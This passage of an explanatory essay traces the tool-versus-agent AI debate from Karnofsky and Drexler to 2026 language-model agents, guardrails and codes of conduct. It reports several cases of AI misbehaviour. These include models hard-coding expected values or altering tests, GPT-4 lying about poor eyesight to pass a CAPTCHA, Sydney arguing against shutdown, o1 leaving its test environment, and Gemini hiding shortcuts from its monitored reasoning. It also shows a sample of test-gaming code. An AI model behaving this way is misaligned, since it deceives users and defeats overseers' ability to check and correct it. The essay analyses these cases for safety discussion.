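| Remaining danger | People who misuse the tool | People who misuse services, and harmful interactions between services |

Drexler does not need Karnofsky's first claim, that reporting can be separated from acting, because he relies on limits to the task instead. On deception, he distinguishes the best plan from the most effective message, much as Grace does, but warns that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. He shares Karnofsky's hope that AI will help with safety research and has a similar view of the remaining danger. His preface suggests that AI systems' own choices are a relatively tractable problem, which leaves the question of how people might choose to use these systems.

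Drexler's references include neither Karnofsky nor Gwern, but they do include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses tool AI. Drexler also thanks Tallinn and Yudkowsky, among many others. His thesis resembles Karnofsky's, but this does not establish influence, and he admits he made little effort to credit ideas properly. Alexander thought that the tool AI discussions, combined with the economist Robin Hanson's picture of many separate AIs, roughly amounted to Drexler's thesis.

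### Would integrated systems do better?

Two AI safety researchers who had discussed the model with Drexler published replies in January 2019. Rohin Shah wrote a summary with objections, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Both expected services to arrive before a single system that could do everything, but doubted that the services would stay competitive once such a system was possible.

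Shah based his doubt on the recent history of deep learning. Researchers had once built vision and language systems from separate, hand-designed parts, but systems trained "end to end", as one whole from input to output, had outperformed them. Shah expected end-to-end systems to outperform collections of services too, once developers had enough data and computing power.

Drexler answered by email that the belief that integrated agents are more efficient came from "an illusion of simplicity". Putting all the functions in one opaque box hides the work without removing it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an agent as simple, but it does not explain why jointly trained systems had been outperforming divided ones. In his report, he also argues that end-to-end training is powerful for a particular task, and that developers can combine several systems trained this way into a broader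 one.

After their exchange, Shah still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones, but he thought they might remain specialised and never search broadly for long-term plans. An integrated system could therefore be hard to understand without being the kind of agent Bostrom feared. Shah continued to worry that training might produce a system containing its own optimising process.

Ngo doubted that people could divide up every task. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He thought that requiring people to specify or understand each module's role would make the system uncompetitive, because people do not know how the best cognitive structures work. He did not object to modules themselves. Many services would also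 need the same abilities, so one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly might be more efficient.

Drexler answered that all complex work involves division of labour, and that a service can have broad knowledge while its task stays narrow. The malaria example fits this argument because chemists and toxicologists already divide that work between them, but Ngo's essay is harder to fit.

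Alexander, whose review appeared in August 2019, raised the related problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler accepted that these might require new designs with a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but he still considered such a system a service. Alexander was unsure whether this was right, and he also wondered whether training AIs in simulated worlds might produce agent-like drives, as evolution had. Drexler replied that human-like skills do not bring human-like goals, since a system can learn many bounded tasks through curiosity and imitation without acquiring aims for its life.

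### Who coordinates the services?

In the malaria example, somebody has to decide which service to use next. Ngo argued that an AI overseer making that decision would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Drexler's model treats coordination as one more service, and Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagreed about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

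Ngo also expected companies to replace people for the sake of efficiency. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler thought people in senior positions would choose to keep their authority. According to Ngo, however, Drexler agreed that such a system would be dangerous and considered this threat more relevant than the others.

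Someone could also assemble an agent deliberately. Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, asked what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to a service that executes plans, and then to the internet. This is Tallinn's master program, built from services. Shah replied that people could still inspect the plans and change the goal, which they could not do with an opaque agent determined to protect its goal. However, a reckless owner could skip the inspection.

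Drexler wrote that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that advanced services would come first and give people time to prepare defences, including systems that detect and contain dangerous agents. Dai doubted there would be such an interval, because he expected somebody to assemble an agent as soon as the parts existed. He also worried that the services most useful for safety might be among the last to arrive.

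Services can do harm without becoming agents. Drexler warned that they could help criminals, disrupt economies and make products more addictive, and he proposed using other services to detect and counter malicious users. Alexander connected this with a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than vaguer ones, such as giving users something of real value. Services that work as instructed could then strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society, even if nobody intends to misuse them.

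## What language-model assistants and agents show about the idea

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Most people first encountered one as a chatbot, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could translate, write code and discuss medicine, but it replied to one message and then did nothing until the next. This looked more like Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, than like the goal-driven machine his critics had described.

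### Early verdicts

In April 2023, Ben West asked readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One answer called both sides "fairly wrong". Its writer said that single systems had become useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI expected, yet were "extremely non-agentic". The writer had expected so much general ability to require agency. Others found the chatbots less passive. Users had reported that Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to talk them out of letting it be shut down.

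Another participant thought developers were plainly heading towards agents, and would admit to having been very wrong if the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete" five years later, in 2028, without anyone having coordinated to keep them that way. Such systems would be unable to take a long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they worked. Agents could do the first of these well before 2028.

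The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a technical reason to expect tools to remain important. Barak's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) treats a language model as a machine that supplies intelligence for others to direct. In comments on the post, Barak estimated that developers used 99.9% of a chatbot's computation to teach it to predict text, and the rest on a light "adapter" that made it useful. A model can learn from trillions of words of existing text, but it could never take so many training steps if it had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak accepted that people would build useful agents, but expected most of the agents' intelligence to come from the text predictor inside them.

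Drexler revisited his model of AI services in 2023 and thought its abstract outline fitted reality quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one model could now translate, summarise and write code. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general agent would be needlessly complex. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. A language model has no goals of its own, he wrote, but it can become a system with goals by playing the role of one.

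Before ChatGPT appeared, Gwern argued that his 2016 essay still stood. He compared agency to security flaws in software, which are present by default and hard to keep out, and thought it would emerge in any sufficiently capable system even if nobody designed it in. Language models learn from text written by people, who make plans and pursue goals, so a model that predicts such text well must be able to continue a plan. Karnofsky does not seem to have published a reassessment of tool AI since his 2016 post, which predates all of these systems.

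### From predicted text to actions

A language model produces only text. To make an agent, a programmer describes some commands in the model's input and runs it inside a loop:

```
history = goal + list_of_commands
repeat:
    text = model(history)
    if text is a final answer:
        show(text) and stop
    result = execute(text)
    history = history + text + result
```

Suppose the goal is to find out whether a television has become cheaper since its owner bought it. The model might first write a command to search the owner's email for the receipt. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the receipt to the history. Given this longer text, the model writes a command to look up the current price, then one to read the shop's refund policy, and finally a message to the owner. The model only predicts what text should come next, while ordinary software accesses the email account and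 runs the other commands.

This loop is Tallinn's master program with a language model as the tool. According to one commenter, somebody connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of outside programmers getting access in June 2020. The loop also supports Karnofsky's first claim, that reporting can be separated from acting, because a programmer can replace execute(text) with show(text) for only some commands.

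Early agents of this kind often failed because small errors accumulate. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time. It would need 99.5% accuracy per step to do about as well on a 200-step task. This accumulation of errors explains why developers began to train models on whole tasks.

In this form of reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check grades each result, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model learns to test its own work, try another approach after a failure and keep going until the check passes. These habits become part of the model, so nobody has to write them into the loop.

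This kind of training weakens the separation. The owner can still remove the line of code that executes commands, but the model has learned to steer towards finishing a task, and its suggestions will reflect that. The training also makes Barak's estimate out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that reinforcement learning would take up a sizable fraction of spending on computing in 2026 or 2027. Prediction may still supply most of what a model knows, but a growing share of the budget goes into teaching it to act.

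### Agents in ordinary use

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the same tasks to skilled people and to a model. It defines the model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

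The exact length of the time horizons is less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the rate at which they doubled by less than 10%. The hours also depend on which people the models are compared with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

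Work inside an AI company is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

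A product's popularity is better evidence of what people want than time horizons, which measure what agents can do. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes them browsing the web, sending email and making purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. At first OpenAI offered them to individuals only on a $100-a-month plan, which an executive attributed to the heavy computing they required. In December, after making its models more efficient, the company extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

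OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that a Dot will take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help "before you ask". Because users don't have to request each job, a Dot somewhat resembles Bostrom's sovereign, though with much narrower aims. In the announcement's television example, described above, the Dot begins a refund request only "once you approve". *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through the ChatGPT Wallet payment feature.

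Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that people might relax their review of a tool's proposals one field at a time. Dots divide work in a similar way, since they do the searching but leave some decisions about money to the user. Karnofsky's third claim was that tools are the default form of AI, and he expected them to remain the normal product. That claim described the chatbots of 2023 much better than it describes the products of 2026, because companies now compete to sell agents that need less supervision.

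Drexler's prediction that people would delegate quick decisions and keep strategic ones for themselves has held up better so far. In a September 2026 post on its research, OpenAI wrote that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated while "humans remain involved".

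### Deception and written reasoning

Karnofsky's second claim, that a tool has no motive to deceive, depended on the tool's report not being scored. With a language model, however, the text is both the plan and the report, and training scores the text. If human raters reward answers that seem helpful, or an automatic check rewards code that passes, the model learns to produce whatever earns the reward.

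Suppose a model must write a function that converts minutes into hours, and three tests check the results for 60, 90 and 120 minutes. The honest solution divides by 60. This one also passes every test:

```
if minutes == 60:  return 1
if minutes == 90:  return 1.5
if minutes == 120: return 2
```

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model occasionally made code pass tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests themselves. Such code can fail on other inputs, but a user who sees only that all the tests passed may not notice. Some users complained that when they objected, the model moved the fixed values to other files. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites the case as evidence that developers cannot get docile tools just by wishing for them. The same page recalls an earlier test in which GPT-4 asked a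 worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned in writing that it should not reveal the truth, then claimed to have poor eyesight.

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and people or other programs can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2012 worry that nobody could understand how a powerful system reached its recommendation, but the checks work only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

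*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the written reasoning part of the score, as in Yudkowsky's argument, and the model learned to leave shortcuts out of it. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

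The finished Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to provoke this, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. A model can behave in these ways without a lasting wish to mislead people, so the lack of an explicit goal in the program, on which Karnofsky relied, gives little protection once training rewards the output.

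### Help with safety research

Karnofsky also hoped that people would use tools to solve the safety problem. OpenAI now aims to do a version of this, and argued in a September post that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. METR has measured a narrower ability. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is a regular part of safety work, and had its own researchers score the designs.

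Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In a related task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

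Reinforcement learning helps to explain the difference from coding, because a program can check repaired software thousands of times an hour, while only experienced researchers can tell whether a new safety test would reveal anything, and they may need months to find out. Karnofsky's "Friendliness" theory would have been similarly hard to check. The improvement within a year supports his fourth claim, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies that people can rely on an AI's answer to a safety question only as far as they can judge it.

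### Misuse or drives of the system's own

Yudkowsky and Soares reject Karnofsky's fifth claim, that the remaining danger is what people do with AI. They argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that models tend to become "more driven" as they become more effective. Developers train a model by rewarding it for succeeding, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and success at harder and longer tasks takes more initiative. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment during an evaluation to fix a broken test. Nobody had asked it to do this, but its training had rewarded finding ways around obstacles.

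The example shows initiative in carrying out an assigned task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more capable systems to have aims that outlast their tasks, but their critics dispute that persistence within a task leads to such aims. In his 2023 update, Drexler still expected the dominant threat to be harmful actions by people, whether from irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power. He also acknowledged that a language model could readily act out the role of a dangerous agent if somebody prompted it to.

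In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates the dangers of powerful AI tools from those of uncontrolled general systems. The first danger he lists for tools is misuse. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today must find a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law, whereas a capable tool could provide the expertise and follow orders. He also lists scams, lost jobs, manipulation and the concentration of power in companies or governments. He regards these as the dangers of AI that people have kept under control, and thinks uncontrolled general systems would be worse. On this view, Karnofsky's fifth claim holds only as long as developers build tools.

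### Building tools on purpose

Aguirre proposes prohibiting systems that fully combine autonomy, generality and high capability.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Among the least problematic |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Among the least problematic |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Among the least problematic |
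| Advanced question-answering system | No | Yes | Yes | Useful, but needs careful management |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |

His "Tool AI" is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes the auction program, which acts without asking anyone. He mainly wants people to keep control. They should make the important decisions, and where a system does act alone, its developers should state the probability of a failure and justify that figure, as engineers do for aircraft. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such guarantees, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but doing so for a large neural network is far more ambitious.

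Aguirre answers the competition argument by proposing limits on computing power, which would stop companies from building ever larger general systems and lead them to invest in better, more specialised ones. He thinks tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI, though some cures would take longer, and that humanity can always build AGI later if it learns to do so safely. To governments he argues that a race between the United States and China would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". Aguirre takes Gwern's economic argument seriously, because his plan assumes that tools need protection from competition with agents. The plan therefore fails if a major developer or country refuses to join.

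Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world and take no actions. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to explain what people say and do without learning to imitate or please them, because they see such learning as a source of deception in present chatbots.

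Bengio and his colleagues also intend Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, so it could be useful without outcompeting them. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high. In the television refund example, it might let the price search through at once and block an email that disclosed the owner's bank details. An automatic check would be much faster than human review, so it would reduce the delay that Gwern's argument depends on. But somebody has to choose to install the guardrail, and it must predict the consequences of an action at least as well as the agent does.

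Microsoft has taken a more modest approach with its own models. In September 2026, as *THE Journal* reported, the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, models may act, but they must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model following the code would report that it could not write the conversion function instead of filling in the three expected values. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

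The code therefore governs agents rather than replacing them with tools. Microsoft accepts that its models will sometimes leave work unfinished that a less scrupulous competitor's models would complete, but its code does not bind competitors. Customers might still prefer a model that reports failure, especially where a hidden shortcut would harm them more than an unfinished job.
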